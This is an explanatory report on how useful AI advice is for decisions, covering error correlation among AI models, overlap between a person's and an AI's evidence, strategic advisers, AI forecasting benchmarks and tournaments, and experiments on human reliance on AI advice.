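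Real AI models fall between copies and independent advisers. One measure of this is the effective number of votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models count as nine independent votes if φ is 0 and as one if φ is 1. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) applies this measure to panels of AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority verdict was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been with independent errors.

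A majority vote can even do worse than the best single voter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote couldn't identify which one. Better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models with the same developer or architecture.

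The evidence on forecasts is weaker. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 questions to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula above, three such forecasts would be worth about 1.2 independent ones. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1). Because the outcome is the same for every model, even two forecasters who shared no misconceptions would have correlated errors, so 0.77 probably overstates how much the models have in common.

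If a panel of AI advisers rarely disagrees, users have some warning that the advisers may not be independent. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how independent advisers' answers would look to someone who can't check them. If there are 20 advisers and each is right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will be on each side 61% of the time. A company that asks one model the same hard question 20 times and nearly always gets the same answer should therefore suspect that it has far fewer than 20 independent opinions. Easy questions also produce agreement, so the company would need some idea of how hard the question is.

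### When the AI knows what the user knows

Correlation neglect can also affect a person with a single AI adviser. If an engineer and an AI have both read the same test report, and the engineer treats the AI's agreement as fresh evidence, she counts the report twice. Amin and colleagues built their model around this mistake. It has four regimes:

- **Augmentation:** the person decides better with the AI than without it.
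- **Impairment:** the person decides worse with the AI.
- **Automation:** the AI alone does best.
- **Complementarity:** the person with the AI does better than either alone.

These can overlap. An AI may improve a person's decisions and still do better without the person.

In the model, a person estimates an unknown quantity from many small pieces of evidence. The person has some of the pieces and the AI has some, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Precision measures how closely a body of evidence determines the quantity. The background knowledge that both start with has precision b, the person's evidence has precision h, and the AI's evidence has precision a. The average squared error is 1/(b + h) for the person alone and 1/(b + a) for the AI alone. If the person combines the two bodies of evidence as if nothing overlapped, the average squared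 error is 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = b + h + a and the second term is the error added by the overlap.

The table applies these formulas to a case in which b and h are both 1 and the person already has two-thirds of the AI's evidence.

| Precision of the AI's evidence | Error: person alone | Error: AI alone | Error: person with AI | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.51 | Person alone (impairment) |
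| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | Person with AI (complementarity) |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 | AI alone (automation) |

Amin and colleagues prove that the gain from an AI's help equals the value of its new information minus a penalty for using it badly. In the top row, someone who allowed for the overlap would gain about 0.01 from the AI. Double counting reduces that gain by about 0.02, which leaves the person slightly worse off than without the AI. When the overlap is below one half, the new information always outweighs the penalty, so any AI helps, however weak. Above one half, a weak AI makes decisions worse, and only a good enough AI helps. When the overlap is very high (above three-quarters in this case), the person with the AI is never the best option.

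Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "inevitable" as AI improves, unless people learn to use it better. That depends on whether the AI can obtain enough evidence. If the person's evidence has a precision of 5 and the overlap is only 0.2, the paper's formula implies that the AI would need a precision of about 16 before it did better alone. It may never reach that precision if much of the relevant evidence is in private conversations or on paper. For a decision such as the August restart, managers presumably know things about their own staff and rivals that aren't in any model's data.

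*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, covers yes-or-no decisions and adds trust, meaning how much weight the person gives the AI compared with what a perfect reasoner would give it. The paper shows that too little trust can partly cancel double counting. For example, a person who is right 76.0% of the time might use a weak AI with an overlap of 0.8. By the paper's formula, their accuracy falls to 75.4% if they fully trust the AI and ignore the overlap, but rises to 76.1% if they give the AI a quarter of that weight. Training people to trust AI more could therefore make some of them less accurate. In the paper's data on people answering multiple-choice questions with older models, users gave the AI only about a quarter of the proper weight. There was too little overlap in the data to determine how far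 they ignored it.

Double counting does little harm in either of these examples, partly because squared error and accuracy weight mistakes in both directions equally. It also makes people too confident, which matters most when one mistake is far worse than the other, as when the company with two copies resumed at a risk of 2.7%.

Two possible remedies follow from the models. Developers could train AI to supply what its users lack, which would lower the overlap. Alternatively, an organisation could collect the person's and the AI's judgements separately and combine them by a fixed rule. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, 2026) found that this did better than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets it examined.

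### Advisers who expect a second opinion

People who receive expert advice increasingly check it with their own AI, and the expert may plan for this. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an adviser who wants the client's final estimate to match a target. The adviser can predict what the client's AI will answer but doesn't know whether the client will ask it.

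Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a consultant puts a risk at 20%, wants the client to reach the same estimate, and expects the client's AI to say 10%. The client has no prior opinion and averages the advice they receive. If the client is certain to ask the AI, the consultant should claim 30%, so that the average is 20%. If there is an even chance that the client will ask, the best claim is 22%, which leaves the client at 16% if they ask the AI and 22% if they don't. The average error is largest when the chance of asking is about two-thirds, and zero when the consultant knows whether the client will ask.

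So even an honest consultant has a reason to exaggerate. The same equations also work for a dishonest consultant, because the target can be anything, including whatever brings in more business. Anyone else who reads the 30%, such as a regulator, gets a distorted figure. In the model, the client never asks why the consultant's numbers have changed. A real client might start to discount them, and the consultant would then have to guess by how much.

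Liu and Sinchaisri also tried a simple version of this strategy on 69 people in a forecasting game. The average error was 24.9 with the adjusted advice and 30.3 without it, but the difference was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The researchers calculated the adjustment from the correct answers, which a real adviser wouldn't have.

### What the models leave out

All of these models take the decision-maker's aim as given. In the restart example, the company bears the whole cost of 100 if its safeguards fail. If the public bore most of that cost and the company bore less than 10, resuming would cost the company less than waiting, even when it knew its safeguards were inadequate. A perfectly accurate adviser could not change the company's choice in that case.

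The models also assume a fixed list of options. In August, OpenAI used smaller runs to test its safeguards before restarting the largest one. An adviser that suggested a step like this might be worth more than one that only estimated the risk of a full restart, but the value of information as calculated here does not include the benefit of new options. The models leave out rivals too. If a laboratory learns that its safeguards are adequate and resumes, its competitors may cut short their own checks to keep up, and a calculation for one company omits that harm.

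The adviser's error rates are the hardest numbers to supply. The company in the example knows that its adviser catches 90% of inadequate safeguards. To estimate that rate from experience to within about six percentage points, it would need to see around 100 cases of inadequate safeguards. Safeguards are inadequate in one restart out of five, so the company would need about 500 restarts, far more than any laboratory will have.

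## Forecasting benchmarks and tournaments

Forecasting is one of the few kinds of advice whose accuracy people can measure well. An AI system can forecast 500 elections, share prices and court rulings, and most of the outcomes will be clear within months. By late 2026, the best AI forecasters had roughly caught up with the best human ones on questions about the next few months. Restarts are rare, and decisions like the August one depend mostly on other kinds of question, for which there is much less evidence of how well AI performs.

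### Scoring a forecast

The standard measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 90%, 70% and 20%, and only the 90% event happens. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, so the Brier score is 0.18. Lower scores are better. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0, and one who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

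Forecasters can expect a worse score under this rule if they exaggerate their confidence. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.25 if they report 90%.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Between two equally calibrated forecasters, the rule gives a better score to the one whose forecasts are sharper, meaning closer to 0% or 100%. Suppose 60 of 200 events happen. A forecaster who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Another answers 90% for 50 of the events, 45 of which happen, and 10% for the other 150, 15 of which happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score of 0.09. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as forecasts that are as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.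 Sharpness matters to decision-makers because an answer of 30% to everything gives them no reason to treat one danger differently from another.

### Parity on ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench continuously tests forecasters on events that haven't happened yet. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that this means no model can have learned the answers in training.

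Each round has 500 questions. Software generates half of them from databases on subjects such as armed conflicts, economic statistics and share prices. Forecasters do well on these dataset questions by looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. The Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because they often require judgement about one-off events.

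The human forecasts in the comparison come from 39 superforecasters who answered one round of questions on July 21, 2024. AI systems have faced different questions since then, so the Institute adjusts scores for question difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. A result of zero means the forecaster was as accurate as the market, and a negative result means the forecaster was more accurate.

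Dominus (2026) calculated these adjusted scores in *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis from August. The superforecasters scored −0.0173 (95% interval −0.0354 to −0.0016), and Cassi, the leading AI system, scored −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055). Cassi breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. It was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, but the two intervals overlap almost completely.

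The Institute also calculated that, if the systems and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce gaps as large as those observed 41% of the time for Cassi, about 15% for two entries from xAI, and 14% for one from Google DeepMind. These figures are too high to rule out a tie, but they don't prove one either, because only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had known outcomes by August. The AI lead looks firmer on dataset questions, where seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

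Good Judgment has a stake in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its *Not So Fast* (2026) raises serious objections. The superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams, which do better than individuals. AI systems have kept improving but are still compared with those 2024 forecasts. Some market questions are also effectively dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

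A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, which accompanied an October 2025 update to the benchmark, had complained of the opposite bias, against AI. The Institute compared a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, and a crowd's median usually beats most of its members. That complaint applies less to Cassi, which combines several models.

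### Copying the market price

Good Judgment also noted that the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. For each market question, ForecastBench includes the price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so a model can do well by repeating that price.

Dominus calculated that a forecaster who copied the market price would score 70.9 on the Brier Index, a version of the Brier score on which always guessing 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Three-quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than that. The superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi scored 76.6. The Institute's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even their forecasts made with the price were typically worse than the price itself.

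Dominus applied a stricter test to 527 entries, adjusting for the number of entries because a few forecasters out of hundreds will look good by luck. In this test, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the market and none was reliably more accurate. Without the adjustment, Cassi and the superforecasters appeared to beat the market, but Dominus estimated that about two entries would do so by chance alone. Dominus argues that these two deserve a more lenient test because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is fair for the superforecasters, but the Institute singled out Cassi because it was already at the top of the same leaderboard.

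The strict test uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which is more accurate than the ten-day-old price in the prompt. An entry could therefore fail the test and still have improved on the price it was given.

Anyone can read the price in an active market for free, so AI forecasters would add most where there is no market. That includes nearly everything a laboratory or a ministry might ask about its own plans, and scores on market questions are weak evidence of how AI forecasters would do there. In a Financial Times test that Good Judgment describes, an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. But its explanation for at least one meeting was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", so the test is no more reassuring about questions without a market.

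### Bots against professionals

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval. In each one, a new panel of ten professional forecasters (Pros) answers some of the same questions as the AI entrants (bots), which avoids relying on an old human baseline. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covers the season from January to April 2026.

Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. It picked the ten best bots on one set of questions and compared them with the Pros on 99 others, so luck on the first set did not carry over to the comparison. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, which partly addresses Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone.

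The head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bot team gave to what actually happened and p is the probability the Pros gave. If the bots give an event a 60% chance, the Pros give it 66%, and it happens, the bots score −9.5. Over the 99 questions, the bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. This means they typically gave the true outcome about 1% less probability than the Pros did, though the real difference could plausibly be anything from 5% less to 2% more. In the four seasons Metaculus ran in 2024 and early 2025, the bots had lost by 9 to 20 points.

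The next season was even closer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports a score of −0.26, far too small to distinguish from zero. The best individual people still have an edge, with four of the ten Pros beating every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so pooling bots' forecasts helps only when the bots are good.

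These results and ForecastBench both point to rough parity, and because they have different weaknesses, they are considerably more convincing together than either would be alone. However, top forecasters now use AI for much of their research, so these contests partly compare AI with people who use AI.

### Tournament wins and trading profits

On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, the winning developer, estimated that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. It beat entries from four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million.

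A win like this is weaker evidence than the FutureEval comparison, because the winner among hundreds of entrants is usually lucky as well as good. Preseen, one of the start-ups, came third in the spring Cup but missed the top five in the summer one, which suggests how much the order can change between seasons. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best. The scoring also favours whoever is closest to the truth for longest, which helps bots because they can update their forecasts around the clock. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such wins to "exhibition results".

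The start-ups also point to their profits. Scott Alexander, a blogger who follows forecasting closely, met one founder whose AI had turned $35 into about $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another founder said his firm was beating the stock market by 25%. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) says the stock-market result could be luck, but he believes both men. The Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers made the Kalshi winnings, which it puts at $1.94 million, and that the return was the sixth-best in the site's history.

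Luck could also produce a gain like that. In a fair game, no betting strategy has more than about a 1 in 55,000 chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million, but if a million people tried, as many as 18 would succeed on average. Kalshi and its rival Polymarket have millions of users. The winner builds forecasting software for a living, which makes skill a more likely explanation, but reporters would not have heard of him if he had lost his $35. FutureSearch, which came fifth in the Cup, gained a more ordinary 6% on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio between June and September.

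Forecasts that a firm publishes before anyone knows the outcomes make a better record. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives the forecasts and reasoning of Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside political experts' forecasts, which cover only six events.

### What would happen if

Conditional forecasts, like the ones OpenAI's managers needed in August, estimate what would happen under each option. They are hard to score because only one option is carried out. Once the company restarts, nobody will learn whether the forecast for waiting was right.

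In November 2026, Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI forecasters about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They seemed not to quite understand what a condition was. The experts he spoke to thought AI still trailed the top superforecasters on conditional questions, but they expected gradual improvement. They were also working on a benchmark that should give a better measure within months.

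Some forecasting errors can be detected before the outcome is known. Suppose a system puts the chance of a restart at 50%, and the chance of an incident at 30% with a restart and 10% without one. Those forecasts imply a 20% overall chance of an incident. If the system gives 35% when asked for that separately, at least one of its answers is wrong.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker because it describes correlation rather than causation. Suppose half of all laboratories have strong safeguards and restart at once 90% of the time, while the other half have weak safeguards and wait 90% of the time.

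| Chance of an incident | Restart at once | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguards | 4% | 2% |
| Weak safeguards | 20% | 10% |
| All laboratories | 5.6% | 9.2% |

Waiting halves the risk for every laboratory, but an accurate forecaster who knew only whether a laboratory had waited would give a higher risk for those that had than for those that hadn't. A manager who treated the bottom row as advice would restart too soon.

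The remedy is to ask about each row separately. Ten yes-or-no factors, like the strength of safeguards, produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but only somewhat expensive to run through an AI. At least one company already tries something like this, according to Astral Codex Ten, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method could fail if the list omits an important factor, which in the restart case might be something only the managers know.

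Nobody can rerun history to check a causal forecast, so the Institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. They can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to find the true effect of the change. They can then measure how much accuracy an AI loses as it moves from ordinary questions to conditional and causal ones. Alexander sees no obvious reason why that loss should differ between the game and the real world. One possible reason it may differ is that Freeciv's rules are fixed and written down, while much of the difficulty in judging a real policy is that nobody knows the rules.

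### Years ahead

Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look, but accuracy falls more slowly for skilled forecasters. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested them over several years. The Cup lasts four months, and the ForecastBench questions with known answers lean towards the shortest horizons, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted. A contest that Alexander and Metaculus plan for 2027 will help a little, since it invites AI agents to forecast roughly 35 events up to a year ahead (Astral Codex Ten, *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest*, 2026).

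Backtesting is a shortcut in which a developer asks an AI about past events as though they hadn't happened yet. Xu and colleagues describe two ways the answer can leak to the AI. It may find documents that contain later information, or its training data may include the outcome. Finnveden proposed training a model only on text from before a cutoff date. This would avoid both problems if the model's searches were limited to the same period, but decision-makers would consult a different model.

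It is also unclear how useful it is to match superforecasters over longer periods. In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. Superforecasters may have much less of an advantage over subject experts on technical questions with a three-year horizon.

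Metaculus has released Autocast, a tool that gives a probability for almost any question. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania describes a livestream in which he and a Metaculus director asked Autocast whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. A good record of forecasting oil prices four months ahead is very little reason to trust its answer.

### AI progress

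Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of unsolved questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. In late November, Zvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #196*, reported that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis, and that a computer could check the proof.

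Forecasters have even been slow to predict AI's progress at forecasting. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). AI roughly matched that score five months later. It hasn't clearly surpassed it, so the 2028 estimate may prove only slightly late. But most superforecasters still seem to have allowed too much time, even though many chose an early date partly because they thought the test favoured machines. Alexander notes that people who simply extended the trend line had long predicted 2026 or 2027.

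How damning this record is depends partly on whether the milestones were independent. If a calibrated forecaster gave each of ten unrelated milestones a 5% chance, the probability of three or more happening would be about 1%. But AI milestones are related, and if they all depend on one underlying rate of progress, several misses may amount to a single mistake about that rate. Some experts therefore treat the failures since 2022 as one large error and expect no particular bias in future forecasts.

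The other explanation is that the usual forecasting method doesn't suit AI. Good forecasters start from how often something has happened before and then adjust a little. In AI, people who reasoned from a big idea, such as the steady returns from training with more computing power, have often done better. If that is the cause, the errors will continue for as long as the trend does. Both explanations fit the same few years of data, so a decision-maker would be wise to prepare for faster progress than the forecasts imply, without assuming that the forecasts will always underestimate it.

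Alexander asked whether an AI forecaster would do better if told to assume a fast timeline. The Institute's experts said no, because the AI raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what would follow. He also considered asking it to forecast a policy's effects assuming superintelligence arrives by 2030. This is another conditional question, on the subject where forecasters have the worst record, and the answer is close to what the people deciding on a pause in 2026 most needed to know.

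### From a probability to a decision

A larger improvement in the Brier score does not always make a forecast more useful for a particular decision. The company in the earlier example should resume training only if the chance of inadequate safeguards is below 10%. If the safeguards turn out to be adequate, an adviser who lowered the company's estimate from 30% to 20% will have improved its Brier score on that question by 0.05, but the company would have waited either way. Lowering the estimate from 12% to 8% would improve the score by only 0.008 but lead the company to resume. Xu and colleagues cite the M6 forecasting competition in finance, where forecasts and results are both easy to count, as evidence that predictive skill is different from making profitable decisions.

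A trader can act directly on a probability, for example by buying when the AI's forecast is 60% and the market price implies 50%. This is probably one reason hedge funds have been the quickest customers, as a founder of Preseen describes them in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Mantic, however, has also sold forecasts to a large American company and the British government. An executive or a minister can do much less with a single number. *Telling the Future* argues that they need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so, and to compare many alternatives.

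AI's low price may therefore matter more than its accuracy. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At those prices, testing 100 variations on a plan would cost over $1 million with people and a few hundred dollars with AI. But each variation is a conditional question, and someone in the organisation has to think of the variations worth testing and be willing to change the plan when the answers are unwelcome.

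## Experiments on individuals who decide with AI advice

Good advice improves a decision only if the person follows it when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. In most experiments, people manage it only partly. They decide better with AI advice than without it, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Researchers have found this pattern with both older and newer AI systems.

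### The pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews experiments that measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The researchers searched 5,126 papers and found 74 that qualified. These covered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, and gave 370 comparisons. Some experiments measured accuracy and others error or quality, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (how widely individual scores vary).

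People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 74% of people without it. But on average, people with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Chance explains a little of the shortfall. If a person and an AI are equally good but each test score is off by a couple of points, the higher score will usually be slightly too high, which makes it harder to beat. This matters only when the two are close in ability, so it can't account for most of the loss when the AI is much better.

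The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When they created something open-ended, such as text or an image, the combination did better (0.19). That gain, based on only 34 comparisons, was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two types of task was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work the person can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two answers. A decision like the August restart involves both kinds of work, because somebody has to devise the options before anyone can choose one.

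Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear loss or gain when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out. But the same team's *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a much larger analysis that updates itself, is evidence that the loss isn't fading as AI improves. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (−0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). The interval overlaps with the one from 2024, so the loss hasn't clearly grown.

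*AutoAnalysis* includes 1,955 comparisons between people with and without AI, but only 171 of them also tested the AI alone. Most studies therefore show that the AI helped people, but not whether people using the AI did better than the AI alone.

### Telling good advice from bad

Suppose a person who can't tell when the AI is right follows its advice in a fixed share p of the cases where they disagree. Her accuracy will be h + p(a − h), where h is her accuracy alone and a is the AI's. This is always between h and a, so she can do better than both the AI and her own unaided judgment only if she can tell good advice from bad.

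| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosing patients | 74% | 92% | 76% |

The first two rows come from experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, with the same design, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI. The hotel result is what the formula gives for people who followed the AI in 78% of disagreements, chosen at random. People may have had some ability to spot the AI's mistakes, but not enough to outperform the AI. With the birds, random picking could have produced at most 81%, so people must have had some idea of when the AI was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging advice about it.

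The third row is from a 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises. Doctors diagnosed cases with or without GPT-4, a model from 2023. Those with GPT-4 gained about a ninth of what they would have gained by copying its answers. The figures are median scores for diagnostic reasoning, so the formula applies only loosely, and the two-point gain could be due to chance.

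Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is the opposite mistake. Someone who always follows an AI that is right 73% of the time will be right 73% of the time. That is an improvement for a person who would be right 55% of the time alone and a loss for one who would be right 81% of the time. Telling people to trust AI less would therefore have helped some participants in these experiments and harmed others, and most people don't know which group they are in. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that language models make this harder because people can use them for almost any task, including many on which nobody has measured their performance.

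### Predicting which ventures would raise money

With newer models, the AI is more often the better of the two. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested this on 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money for products that don't exist yet. The projects were still raising money in early November 2025, so neither people nor models could know the results.

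About 20 AI models each compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, and predicted which would raise more money. The researchers ranked the projects by their number of wins. They also recruited 346 managers online, who made three comparisons each, and combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper, while on camera and without using any technology. The models and the people all worked from the same summaries of about 500 words.

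The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the actual ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74. The investors ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the managers scored 0.19. Averaging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's lowered the score to 0.67.

This was partly because the investor was less accurate than Gemini and partly because the investor largely agreed with it. If two rankings have correlations a and h with the outcome and r with each other, an equal average of them scores about (a + h)/√(2 + 2r). The average scored 0.67, which implies that r was about 0.58. With the same accuracy from the investor, the average would have scored higher than Gemini only if r had been below about 0.29. At 0.58, even the best possible weighting would have improved on Gemini's score by less than 0.01.

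The result is narrow because nobody in the study saw AI advice. The researchers combined the rankings afterwards, and Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that people who talked to the AI while deciding might have done better. The researchers identified Gemini as the best model only once the outcomes were known. The models' average score was about 0.51, only slightly higher than the best investor's. When the researchers repeated the test on 26 other projects, the models' ranking changed considerably, so a company choosing a model in advance couldn't count on getting the best one. With only 30 projects, even the gap between Gemini and the best investor was not quite significant at the 5% level.

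The summaries may also have favoured the models. GPT-5 wrote them, and they left out the pictures and backers' comments, either of which might have helped an experienced investor.

The managers also did much better on a different measure. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five, about the same as the better models' picks. The best investor's picks raised 50% as much as the actual top five, and random picks would have averaged 19%. An investment fund would care more about this measure than about the order of the failures. But one project raised about 41% of the actual top five's total, so a single good pick makes a large difference to the score.

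### Bad advice that seemed to help

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people could consult an AI while forecasting six quantities, such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea. They made their forecasts in November 2023, more than five weeks ahead. One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. The researchers deliberately made the second group's AI bad by instructing the same model to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar things had happened before. A control group had a weaker model that the researchers had told not to make forecasts.

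People who used the good assistant had an average error 24% lower than the control group's, and those who used the bad one had an average error 28% lower. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Yet the bad assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions. For example, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, while the good one overestimated it by 20%.

Much of this is explained by one question, about the total computing power of the Bitcoin network. The answer was an enormous number in the technical unit used, and many people may have confused the quantity with Bitcoin's price in dollars. The typical answer from people with the bad assistant was about 100,000 times higher than from people with the good one, and closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues' explanation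 is plausible, but they decided to leave the question out only after seeing the data, so the evidence that better advice leads to better forecasts is weaker than it looks.

Even without that question, the bad advice helped. The researchers suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model makes people think harder. Another explanation is that many participants may have known so little about the subjects that a biased forecast was still closer than their own guess. Xu and colleagues note that the trial can't separate these explanations. It also can't show whether people improved on the assistant's own forecasts. Nor can it show whether they did better than they would have with no AI, because even the control group had an assistant.

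The researchers expected the AI to help weaker forecasters more, but they found no difference. They could have missed a real difference, though, because they judged each person's skill from only three short questions.

The effect on groups may matter more to an organisation. Leaving out the Bitcoin question again, people with the bad assistant were individually more accurate than the control group, but their median forecast had almost twice the error of the control group's median (0.28 against 0.15). A likely reason is that people who consulted the same biased assistant made similar mistakes, which didn't cancel out. With all six questions included, however, the bad assistant's group had the most accurate median of the three, so this result also depends on dropping one question.

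### Who gained from a business adviser

AI advice seems to have helped small business owners in Kenya who were already doing well and harmed those who weren't. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 owners and gave a random selection of them a GPT-4-based adviser they could message on WhatsApp. The owners were making real decisions with their own money. The experiment lasted five months, and the researchers measured the businesses' revenues and profits.

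The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the adviser had no significant effect on average. But it lowered the performance of businesses that had been doing poorly by nearly 10%, and may have raised the performance of those that had been doing well by more than 15%.

The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they chose to follow different parts of it. According to *AI and jobs* (2025), a review that covers the trial, an exploratory analysis of the chats found that weaker owners tended to act on generic suggestions, such as lowering prices or advertising more. These often reduced revenue or raised costs when they didn't suit the business. Suppose a shopkeeper buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100. If she cuts the price to 90, her profit on each one halves, and she has to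 sell twice as many to earn the same. Cutting prices makes sense for some shops, but she needs to know her customers to tell whether it makes sense for hers.

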